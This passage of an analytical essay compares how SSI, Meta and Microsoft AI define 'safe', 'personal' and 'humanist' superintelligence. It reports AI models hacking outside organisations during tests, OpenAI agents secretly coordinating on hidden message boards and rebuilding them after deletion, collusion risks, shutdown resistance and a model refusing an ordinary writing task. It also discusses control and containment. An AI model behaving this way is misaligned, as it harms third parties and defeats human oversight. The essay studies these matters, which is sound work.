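The company has had little trouble raising money without a product. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that it has raised about $8 billion in three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The company's valuation rose from $5 billion in the first round to $32 billion in the second. Its backers include Alphabet, which has AI models of its own, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

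Along with its investment, Nvidia gave SSI access to its newest computers. In their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the companies promised to increase SSI's computing power by "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as planning to reach this within 12 months because its research was now "worth scaling". The announcement described the goal as a "robustly aligned" AI and repeated the founding promise of one goal and one product. It would have been a good occasion to explain how safety was staying ahead, but it reported no safety results. Nvidia had seen some of the secret research before investing, so it knew more than the public did. But it was also buying a stake in a customer, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent inspector.

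That summer Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in the company, said its first model would appear in August. On 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the launch was days away. It also said, without giving a source, that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The model could supposedly learn permanently from a document by changing its own weights, the internal numbers that determine its responses. Globes cited experts who doubted that the company had made a safer model, though some thought this one should lose fewer of its safety restraints as it learned than earlier attempts had.

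Safe Superintelligence had not released a model, product or research paper by 25 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to FutureSearch, Safe Superintelligence's updates page lists only funding rounds, leadership changes and computing deals, with no sign of such a framework. Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that he hoped to make some of the company's safety work public.

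This silence might be a sign of caution, because a company that doubts its system is safe ought not to release it. But it could also mean that the company's research has failed or its safety work has fallen behind. FutureSearch gives a 40 per cent chance that nothing will appear by the end of 2028.

### What the label rules out

The four tests of whether a label has content give different answers for the company's business plan and for its adjective.

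| Test | Selling nothing before superintelligence | Making the superintelligence safe |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exclude anything profitable? | Yes: chatbots, programming tools and other interim products | In principle, any profitable but dangerous system |
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, by checking whether the company sells anything | No, because the company has published no test |
| Who judges? | Anyone | The company |
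| What has it cost? | More than two years of possible sales | Impossible to tell from outside |

Most of what outsiders can check is in the business plan, which Sutskever has softened. The plan has also cost the company less than it might seem, because investors have supplied billions of dollars in place of sales. Turning down Meta is better evidence of commitment, although it shows more clearly that Sutskever wanted to stay independent than that he would put safety first. If the company begins a gradual release without also publishing a test of safety, it will give up the one promise that anyone can verify.

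The best defence of the name is that people often commit to a goal before anyone can specify it. The founders of a malaria charity need not know what the cure will look like. Sutskever makes a similar point about systems that don't exist yet and are hard to imagine. A definition of "safe" written in 2024 might have described the wrong dangers and led the company to work towards passing a bad test. The word "safe" in the name also reminds employees of their goal and gives them grounds to object if the company moves away from it.

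The main criticism is that the name claims a result nobody has shown how to achieve. In *OpenAI co-founder's new company promises 'Safe Superintelligence'*, Ulanoff argues that there is no such thing as safe superintelligence and says he would have preferred "Responsible Superintelligence". His comparison to a soapbox race without brakes doesn't prove that safety is impossible, but he has a good point about the name. A company can promise to behave responsibly because it controls its own conduct, but it can't honestly guarantee that research will succeed.

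The malaria comparison does not hold if the project fails. A charity that finds no cure leaves the world with as much malaria as before, but a company that built a superintelligence without making it safe could leave the world far worse off. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has also said it will advance capabilities as fast as possible. Sutskever may be right that nobody can yet define a safe superintelligence, but he could still say what evidence would make the company stop and who outside it would be allowed to examine that evidence.

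## "Personal": Meta

Safe Superintelligence has barely defined "safe," whereas Meta has explained "personal" at length. Zuckerberg used the word in four texts between June 2025 and August 2026. In the first it meant little more than a product for everyone, but by the fourth he had based a theory of AI safety on it.

### From a memo to a manifesto

Mark Zuckerberg's memo to staff of 30 June 2025, reproduced in full in Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg’s memo on Meta’s new superintelligence AI effort* (2025), doesn't define "personal". Zuckerberg lists Meta's advantages: more computing power than "smaller labs", products that reach billions of people, a lead in smart glasses, and a company structure that allows "vastly greater conviction and boldness". He compares Meta with no rivals other than the smaller labs, and criticizes them only for their size. He doesn't mention safety,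 and the new division's name, Meta Superintelligence Labs, doesn't include the word "personal".

He first described a bad kind of superintelligence a month later, in Meta's public letter. It would be centrally directed, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". He wrote that a personal superintelligence would instead know its user deeply and help that person reach goals, have adventures and be a better friend. He also predicted that glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become people's main computers.

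The letter has only two sentences on safety risks. In one, Zuckerberg says Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Until then, Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download and run them without Meta. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took the remark as a hint that Meta might stop doing this. In 2025, Zuckerberg therefore treated safety as a reason to distribute superintelligence less widely.

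A year later, Zuckerberg treated it as a reason to distribute superintelligence more widely in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), an opinion piece published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. He wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, and whether a few institutions would keep it to themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he proposed three principles: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He also wondered why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. *Mark Zuckerberg warns against AI power concentration* describes this as a jab at Altman and at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It adds that Microsoft's chief executive,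 Satya Nadella, praised the broader message.

On 10 August Zuckerberg expanded the article into a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, while Meta is the one building it mainly for individuals. OpenAI has also used similar language about decentralized power.

All four texts promise superintelligence to everyone, and the last three say that individuals should direct it. In 2025 Meta contrasted this with superintelligence that takes people's jobs, but by 2026 the contrast was with superintelligence that too few people hold. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they "rationalize" this as responsible. Safe Superintelligence originally planned to release nothing before superintelligence, which Sutskever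 considered the safe way to build it, and that plan comes close to what Zuckerberg describes.

The essay still discusses automation, but as the opposite of invention. Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will use it to invent valuable new things before they use it to automate existing jobs. That is possible, but he also expects small groups with personal agents to run large businesses, which is itself a kind of automation. He thinks there will be more companies and no fewer jobs overall.

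Meta's advertising business is another counterexample. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that Meta's Advantage+ system automates work that media buyers used to do, and that advertisers were spending on it at a rate of more than $75 billion a year by mid-2026.

### Safety as a balance of power

A system can be "personal" without being obedient. Zuckerberg closes this gap in Meta's 2026 essay by arguing that safety depends mainly on who has superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

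1. People's values and interests conflict, so no single system can be aligned with everyone.
2. A single dominant superintelligence would therefore serve some people at the expense of others, however well its makers meant.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in democracies and markets.
4. If everyone has a superintelligent agent working for their own goals, the agents will keep one another in check too.
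5. The best route to safety is therefore to give superintelligence to everyone.

He illustrates the fourth step with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often hire the better lawyer.

The argument also depends on a new meaning for "alignment". Zuckerberg defines it as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", rather than by what a system's makers intend. He complains that a leading model refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. His definition of alignment is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, but he doesn't conceal it. He tells readers that he rejects the usual view and gives his reasons, as Aberdein asks of people who redefine words.

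The first two steps are the strongest. It is hard to imagine a system that everyone on Earth would consider benevolent, and a company that controlled the only superintelligence would have alarming power even if the system worked perfectly. The fourth step is harder to accept. Two good lawyers produce a fair result partly because a judge applies the same law to both, and Zuckerberg doesn't say what would fill that role for superintelligent agents. The agents may not be equal either. He says Meta will offer free versions but auction additional computing power, so richer people could still have more capable agents. PPC Land notes that he never discusses broad but unequal access.

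He also claims that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it serves them. He concludes that once billions of people use such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But people use many things that don't serve them well, including some social media. Popularity would also be poor evidence of how an agent behaves when more is at stake, because it could earn its users' trust by behaving well in ordinary tasks and then behave differently.

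### Newton's objection

The technology journalist Casey Newton replied to the essay in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He is most worried that the essay treats AI safety as a matter of distributing power and neglects control over the systems themselves. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the rivals that Zuckerberg seems to criticize.

Newton cites recent incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked people and organisations during routine tests of their cyber abilities, and OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate. He argues that if developers struggle to contain such models in a test, they shouldn't speed up both the models' improvement and their release to everyone. He adds that Zuckerberg doesn't explain how a balance of power would deal with a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic.

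He has a good case on biological weapons. Meta's essay proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, but Zuckerberg also writes that if harmful examples emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting afterwards works for harms that start small. A pandemic needs only one successful attacker, and even if everyone's agent could design a vaccine, factories would still need time to make it. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw in widely used software can send the same repair to everybody.

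Newton is less fair when he says Zuckerberg doesn't see loss of control as the danger. Zuckerberg calls human control over AI "the ultimate question of balance of power", and includes "AI itself" in his list of those who must not hold too much of it. For him, losing control of a superintelligence is one more way for power to become concentrated. But his remedy for concentration among people, giving everyone an agent, works only if the agents do what people tell them.

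He does propose a response to the hardest case, recursive self-improvement, the process that could drive an intelligence explosion. A self-improving system, he writes, might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else with a fraction of the world's computers. He wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

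Zuckerberg's own figure implies that holding a majority of the world's computers would guarantee little. Suppose that 10 per cent of the world's computing power goes to a self-improving system that uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else. If the world's original total counts as 1, the system has the equivalent of 10 and everyone else has 0.9, so the system is about eleven times as strong as everyone else combined. To keep it from being stronger than everyone else combined, people would have to hold its share below 1 per cent or pass its discoveries on to their own agents almost at once, before anyone had much time to check them.

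Zuckerberg also accepts that a self-improving system would pursue its own goals. He writes that this "is not inherently harmful by itself" as long as people keep the balance of power. He asks labs to watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. A company that followed his advice would run at least one very powerful system that was not personal in any sense.

### The best reply available to Meta

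Meta could answer that nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence, so a sensible plan should limit the damage when control fails. If several labs had built different superintelligences, the others might contain one that escaped its lab's control, but nothing of similar ability could oppose the world's only one. Meta could add that keeping a model inside the lab doesn't ensure control over it, since Platformer itself traces the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be isolated. Zuckerberg says companies dealing with such incidents relied on open models to repair their systems.

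In practice, Meta doesn't rely on distribution alone. According to PPC Land, the safety report it published with its Muse Spark 1.1 model in July 2026 covered loss of control. In September, Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it would hold back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing.

This is a better argument than the one about lawyers, but it requires the systems to differ from one another. A billion agents running the same Meta model would share its faults and might all fail in the same way. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with an AI's help, reports a similar objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI. Goertzel says that balancing power among a system's users does not balance control of the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence,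 Meta still has final control. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he writes that several labs with different values would check each other better than one.

Different agents might also cooperate when people need them to compete. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their secret message boards after the company found and deleted them. Competing human institutions sometimes collude too, and societies have laws and investigators to deal with this. Zuckerberg would need to explain who could detect collusion among agents more capable than any investigator.

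### The hack before the essay

On 5 August 2026, five days before the essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described this as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company. Meta said a mistake by its evaluation partner had let the model reach the internet (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

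Fortune ran the Associated Press story about the essay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), and noted in its headline that the essay came "days after" the hack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked the reporters what made Meta think it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

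Zuckerberg cites the Hugging Face incident in the essay but leaves out Meta's. He had published the same three principles eight days before the disclosure, which suggests he didn't invent the balance-of-power argument as a distraction, although Meta may have known about the hack by then.

The incident does raise questions that a theory of distribution leaves open, and that would matter just as much if everyone had a copy of the model. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who at Meta could approve running a model with weakened refusals on cyber tasks, and what the company had changed in how it isolates and trains models.

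### The commitments of 2026

Meta attached several promises and proposals to the essay, and only some of them have much to do with "personal".

| Measure | Details | Does it follow from the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Muse Spark Open in October | Yes: people can run them without Meta |
| A fully private mode for agents | Promised without a date | Yes: even Meta could not see the user's information |
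| A role for the independent board | Directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review each release against them | No: any lab could do this, whatever it called its product |
| Early access for government | A proposal to all leading labs | No: it puts the government ahead of individuals |
| A community fund | $1 billion for US communities where Meta owns and operates data centres | No |

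Meta has acted on the first promise. Its new division initially kept its weights private, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was proprietary. Muse Glimmer, which came out with the essay, can run on a personal computer. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, which it said could run on a high-end Apple desktop (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

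Meta has not released the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta launched it three days before Muse Spark Open, and that Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping the weights. Meta thus went back to the caution of the 2025 letter, though this isn't quite the hoarding that Zuckerberg had warned about, since others can use the model. Meta can still change or withdraw Muse Wonder, but it can't take back copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded.

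The board's new role is the most surprising promise, given the memo. In 2025 Zuckerberg boasted that Meta's structure let it act boldly. In 2026 he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors may find it hard to stop him. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, and a board that took its job seriously would cause such delays. Still, this is the only one of the five measures that would let someone other than Zuckerberg block an unsafe release.

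Under a voluntary American framework, developers can already give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Zuckerberg wants labs to share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials can start repairing vulnerable systems earlier without delaying the release. He argues that those who protect society need more power than those who threaten it. That is reasonable, but it is in tension with his warnings about government tyranny and his support for a balance of power that favours individuals.

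The community fund is a response to opposition to data centres. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, the $1 billion is for teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure. Zuckerberg cites Richland Parish in Louisiana as a community that has benefited, and says extra tax revenue there paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers. Newton replies that officials there unveiled the project after dozens of non-disclosure agreements and no public meetings. The residents had little of the individual power that the essay celebrates.

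### An advertising company's agent

The essay never uses the word "advertising" or names Facebook or Instagram, but it uses "balance of power" 23 times, by PPC Land's count. Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and pays for most of what Zuckerberg describes. Analysts were already saying in August 2025 that investors saw superintelligence as a way to improve Meta's products and sell more advertisements (Fortune, 2025).

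Meta already reaches billions of people and sells them glasses, so it had good reason to choose the label "personal" and present service to individuals as a virtue. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newton adds that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's interests. They include faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and protection for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

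PPC Land also calls the essay an attempt to set the terms of the American debate on AI policy "before that debate hardens". This is close to the pre-emption hypothesis, and Meta's conduct fits it. Zuckerberg asks policymakers to be sceptical of anything that centralizes superintelligence, and Newton reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws. But the essay came too late to show why Zuckerberg chose the label. He had introduced "personal" more than a year earlier, in a memo that mentions neither regulation nor any dangerous kind of superintelligence, and he seems to have found a political use for the word afterwards.

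If the agent is personal only in the way a personal banker is, the label rules out little by the four tests of content. It hasn't kept Meta from serving institutions, since *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises Meta's models for "personal and professional" tasks. If the agent really belongs to its user, Meta has to give up valuable things, such as training on private conversations. According to Axios, Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its Meta AI assistant, although it recently added an incognito mode.

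Outsiders could judge much of this. They can examine open weights, and security researchers could test whether a private mode blocks Meta's access. They can't check the "significant majority" of computing power, because Zuckerberg gives no figure. "Superintelligence" is no easier to measure than "personal". Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, complains that Meta can count any feature it releases as progress towards superintelligence and assign anything its models can't do to a future version.

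The label has probably required little sacrifice from Meta so far. When open models helped it to stand out, the company gave away models weaker than its best. A private mode would be a bigger sacrifice, because Meta could no longer see what people tell the assistant with the most information about them. Zuckerberg writes that his own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. If a billion people had such an agent, shops would pay a lot for it to buy from them, and he doesn't say whether Meta would accept the money.

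## "Humanist": Microsoft AI

Zuckerberg complains that other labs will keep superintelligence from the public, but Suleyman worried more that nobody would be able to control it. When he announced Microsoft's version in November 2025, he explained "humanist" mostly as a set of limits on the system itself. His launch text describes the unwanted kind of superintelligence more openly than the other two do. During 2026, Microsoft turned parts of his description into rules, and Suleyman argued with Anthropic over whether AI might be conscious.

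### The definition

In the announcement, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". That definition would exclude very little, since every AI company says its products serve people. But he adds that the systems are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", so Microsoft would build them for particular jobs such as diagnosing disease. They would also work "within limits" and without "high degrees of autonomy".

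"Tend towards" leaves room for exceptions, and he doesn't say how much autonomy is too much. He was firmer the same month in a Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence" and that it must remain subordinate to humanity forever. But his short definition on his team's web page doesn't mention domains. It describes AI that stays "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", which a completely general system could also be.

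Suleyman contrasts humanist superintelligence with "an unbounded and unlimited entity" that its makers design to beat all humans at all tasks and that keeps improving itself. He objects to a type of machine, whereas Meta objects to a distribution of power. He accuses no company by name, though he rejects "narratives about a race to AGI".

He also says he thinks of the project as humanist superintelligence "to clearly indicate this isn't about some directionless technological goal", or "a mountain for its own sake". His stated reason for choosing the word is therefore to tell people what the technology is for. That fits sincere belief, recruitment and marketing at least as well as it fits a plan to obtain an exemption from a future ban.

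Another passage fits the pre-emption hypothesis better. Suleyman describes a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. A company that accepts limits could then lose to one that doesn't, so he calls for coordination among companies and governments and for "an industry shift in approach". Microsoft would benefit commercially if everyone else had to accept its limits, but anyone who thought the limits were necessary would also want them to apply to everyone.

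Suleyman promises more than safety. He writes that "contained, value aligned, safe" are "basics but not enough", because a humanist system must also support human roles instead of taking them away. He also says it would serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Nobody could promise that literally, so he presumably means that a sufficiently narrow system would be manageable even if researchers never learned to align a general one. If so, the promise depends heavily on the systems staying narrow.

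### Is a limited system a superintelligence?

Mustafa Suleyman describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks. He says such a system would have an open-ended "learning to learn" ability and would probably keep improving across every conceivable activity. A system restricted to one field wouldn't fit that description.

Suleyman's main example is medical. Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which presents a patient's symptoms for diagnosis. According to Suleyman, it diagnosed 85 per cent of cases correctly, while doctors reach about 20 per cent at most and need to order many more expensive tests. He considers this progress towards a "medical superintelligence" and expects one within a few years.

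There is a good case for calling this something else. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but people don't call them superintelligences. A diagnostic system that can't draft a contract or design a bridge belongs in the same category, even if it saves many lives. On this view, "humanist" works rather like "fake", because the system it describes lacks the generality needed to be a superintelligence. Suleyman partly concedes this when he writes that people should consider avenues away from superintelligence as well as towards it, or "an altogether alternative form of it".

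On the other hand, medicine is much broader than chess. Suleyman's system would plan and predict in working hospitals as well as diagnose, and a machine that surpassed doctors at everything they do would need a wide range of abilities. He also imagines a series of such systems, which together might exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work even if none did so alone.

Clean energy strengthens this case but weakens his argument about safety. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, and he expects AI to help invent materials and batteries, run electricity grids, improve supply chains, remove carbon from the air and achieve fusion power. One system that did all of this would hardly be narrow. Microsoft could divide the work among specialised systems, but someone would have to coordinate them. If an AI did that (Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator"),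 the combination would be general again.

Suleyman's remaining example, an AI companion for everyone, isn't limited to a particular domain. It would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which sounds a lot like Meta's personal superintelligence. But Suleyman wants the companion to "push back in your best interests", while Zuckerberg wants an agent that pursues whatever goals its user has.

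Suleyman expects fewer control problems because the systems would be focused. This reason for confidence weakens each time Microsoft broadens them, even as the word "superintelligence" becomes more accurate. The limit on autonomy may be a better foundation. A system could know more than anyone about everything, which most definitions would count as superintelligence, and still act only when a person approved each step. But that person might not understand the steps well enough to know which ones to refuse.

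### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft had only recently become free to pursue superintelligence. Its earlier agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. The cap was set in FLOPS, which roughly indicate how much computing power goes into training a model (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The companies then renegotiated the deal and lifted these restrictions. Axios reported that Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, and other leading researchers would shift their focus to humanist superintelligence.

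Microsoft made the announcement the month after campaigners published their call for a prohibition, but also as soon as it was free to do so. That new freedom explains the timing at least as well as an expected norm does.

The contract may also help explain the definition. A company that can't train the largest models has good reason to work on specialised uses such as diagnosis, so "domain specific" may describe what Microsoft was already good at, and Suleyman could have turned that existing practice into a principle. However, Albergotti reported that Microsoft would put human control first even if that meant giving up maximum capability. If Microsoft only wanted to show investors that it was catching up, it had little reason to volunteer for a new limit just after the contract's limit had ended.

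The old contract did better on the four tests of content than the later definition. It kept Microsoft from building something it clearly wanted to build, it set the limit in countable units, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in enforcing it. The limit was meant to protect a business arrangement, not the public, but a safety limit could take the same form. Suleyman's announcement contains no comparable numerical limit.

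### When Microsoft would stop

Unlike Safe Superintelligence's founders, Suleyman has said what would make his company stop development. In December 2025 he told a Bloomberg interviewer that Microsoft wouldn't continue developing a system "that has the potential to run away from us". According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he said everyone ought to share this view but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry".

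How much Suleyman promised depends on the word "potential". A month earlier, he had written that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, had a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than people. If nobody can rule out a loss of control, every such system has the potential to run away, and he was promising never to build one. That would be a remarkable promise, though consistent with a commitment to narrow systems.

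He may instead have meant that Microsoft would stop if it saw signs of danger. It would then have to decide which signs count and who should look for them. Suleyman had asked "who makes that assessment?" in his November post but did not answer it.

He has also been reluctant to put numbers on the danger. In September 2026 he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was "not really a helpful frame" to say, as Anthropic's head of alignment Evan Hubinger had, that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Such figures are guesses, but a company that intends to stop when the risk gets too high needs some way to estimate it. Without one, the decision depends on the judgement of executives who may be under pressure to continue.

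### General models in 2026

In June 2026, seven months after the announcement, Suleyman introduced seven models for images, voice, transcription, coding and reasoning. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, handles software engineering and advanced mathematics, and Microsoft reported that people preferred it to Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models, in blind comparisons. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft was building a "superintelligence lab" and a "hill-climbing machine", engineers' slang for something that improves by repeated small steps. The second phrase is slightly at odds with his earlier objection to climbing mountains for their own sake.

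Microsoft's project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, fits the 2025 definition much better. The two organisations are developing a healthcare model that they expect to outperform general-purpose systems in clinical reasoning. The model is specialised and has an obvious purpose, and the Mayo Clinic will own it rather than a technology company. The Mayo Clinic will use it first in its own hospitals, and Microsoft will offer it to other organisations after validation.

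Microsoft also lets customers train its models further on records of their own work. It says a version for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. These systems are specialised too, but they start from broader models, so "domain specific" describes how customers use them more than what they can do. Specialising a broader model gives less protection than building one that never had the broader abilities, because someone could use those abilities for another purpose.

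In June, Microsoft AI's home page still had the headline "Humanist Superintelligence" above an invitation to explore the models.

### The code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself and opened a six-week public consultation on it. The title of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* keeps "humanist" but replaces "superintelligence" with "AI". The larger ambition remains, since *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page document as meant to preserve "meaningful control" over superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027. But the new title shows that Microsoft can use "humanist" without "superintelligence", so it would be able to keep the label if "superintelligence" ever became an embarrassment.

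According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the code's core idea is that people matter more than AI. Suleyman had used nearly the same words as a heading in his November post. Herrera reports that the code applies this idea through a chain of command and a set of constraints. A chain of command settles whose instructions a model should follow when, for example, a user and the model's developer want different things.

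Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) picks out three requirements:

- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
- It must communicate in ways that humans can understand.
- It must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

Microsoft's rule on shutdown requires an AI to put accepting correction above completing its task. The rule addresses the well-known problem that an AI trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. It can have this reason without fearing death or wishing to survive, as long as it has a goal and understands enough to see what would interfere with it.

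The rule on violations addresses a similar problem. Developers who reward an agent only for results may teach it that breaking into a computer is worthwhile when that gets the job done. Treating any attempt that involves a violation as a failure removes this incentive, but only if somebody notices the violation. Punishing only the violations that are caught could also make the agent better at avoiding detection, so the rule needs support from the one on communication. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning. This would rule out the kind of secret message boards that OpenAI's agents had used.

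Writing rules down doesn't ensure that a model will follow them. Suleyman told Reuters that the code is a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models. Anthropic has had a constitution for its Claude models for years, yet Claude models were among those that hacked outsiders during tests in 2026. The code may be most useful as a standard that lets people say clearly when something has gone wrong.

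The code's scope is also narrower than its title might suggest. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code applies to Microsoft's own models but not to the ones it hosts for other developers. A customer could therefore buy an AI service from Microsoft that the code doesn't cover.

Microsoft released the code during a debate about slowing AI down. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier, warning that companies were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan to slow development two days before the release. Suleyman told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant telling responsible third parties how capable models are. He saw several obstacles to having outside evaluators work inside labs, including the difficulty of finding a neutral evaluator, and he wouldn't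 say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had hinted at.

This is better evidence for pre-emption than anything in the launch post. By September 2026 any developer could see that rules might be coming, and a company that already had a code would be well placed to influence them. However, Reuters reports that Microsoft had been working on the document for five to six months, so the work began well before that month's argument. The American government was not about to impose anything similar either, since President Trump had just called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated. The pressure came largely from rival labs and their employees. None of this evidence shows what Suleyman expected when he chose the word "humanist" ten months earlier.

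### The dispute with Anthropic

Suleyman's November post doesn't mention consciousness, but he had already argued in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* that developers could build a system that convincingly imitates consciousness without being conscious. He thought this would take two or three years and require no expensive new training, and he called the arrival of such a system "inevitable and unwelcome". *Microsoft AI chief says it’s ‘dangerous’ to study AI consciousness* reported his views in August 2025, three months before he announced humanist superintelligence.

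In a discussion of Suleyman's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought it was an honest attempt to grapple with the future, even if others might accuse him of "safety washing". Another worried that Suleyman would take "humans matter more than AI" to mean that there are no valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds.

He came close to saying so in a September 2026 essay, "A warning about 'model welfare'". Model welfare is the idea that people might owe AI systems some moral consideration. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, Suleyman says people shouldn't treat models as though they had feelings, preferences or rights. He argues that consciousness is the foundation of our ethical, legal and political systems, that the evidence doesn't justify sharing rights with AI, and that doing so would make AI harder to contain and align.

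In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, he also warns that belief in conscious AI would worsen people's delusions and dependence and "complicate existing struggles for rights". If people thought a system could suffer, or had a right not to be shut down, they might campaign for laws to protect it.

Suleyman has been blunter about Anthropic in conversation. techyes.pages.dev reports that he told the podcast *Decoder* that some people at the company had anthropomorphized Claude's design so much that it had "tricked them" into seeing glimmers of consciousness that they had put in it themselves. He said he didn't want to contend with a superintelligence that had "ideas about its own suffering".

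Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that it doesn't know whether Claude has well-being or experiences anything like satisfaction or discomfort. It also says it will interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they have about future releases. These measures are modest. Anthropic still retires the models, so interviewing them hardly amounts to granting a right not to be shut down.

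Suleyman's strongest point is about design. If a developer trains a model on text suggesting that it might have feelings, the model's later talk of feelings is poor evidence that it has any. But a developer that trained a model to deny having feelings would learn nothing from its denials. Both developers would need evidence other than what the model says about itself.

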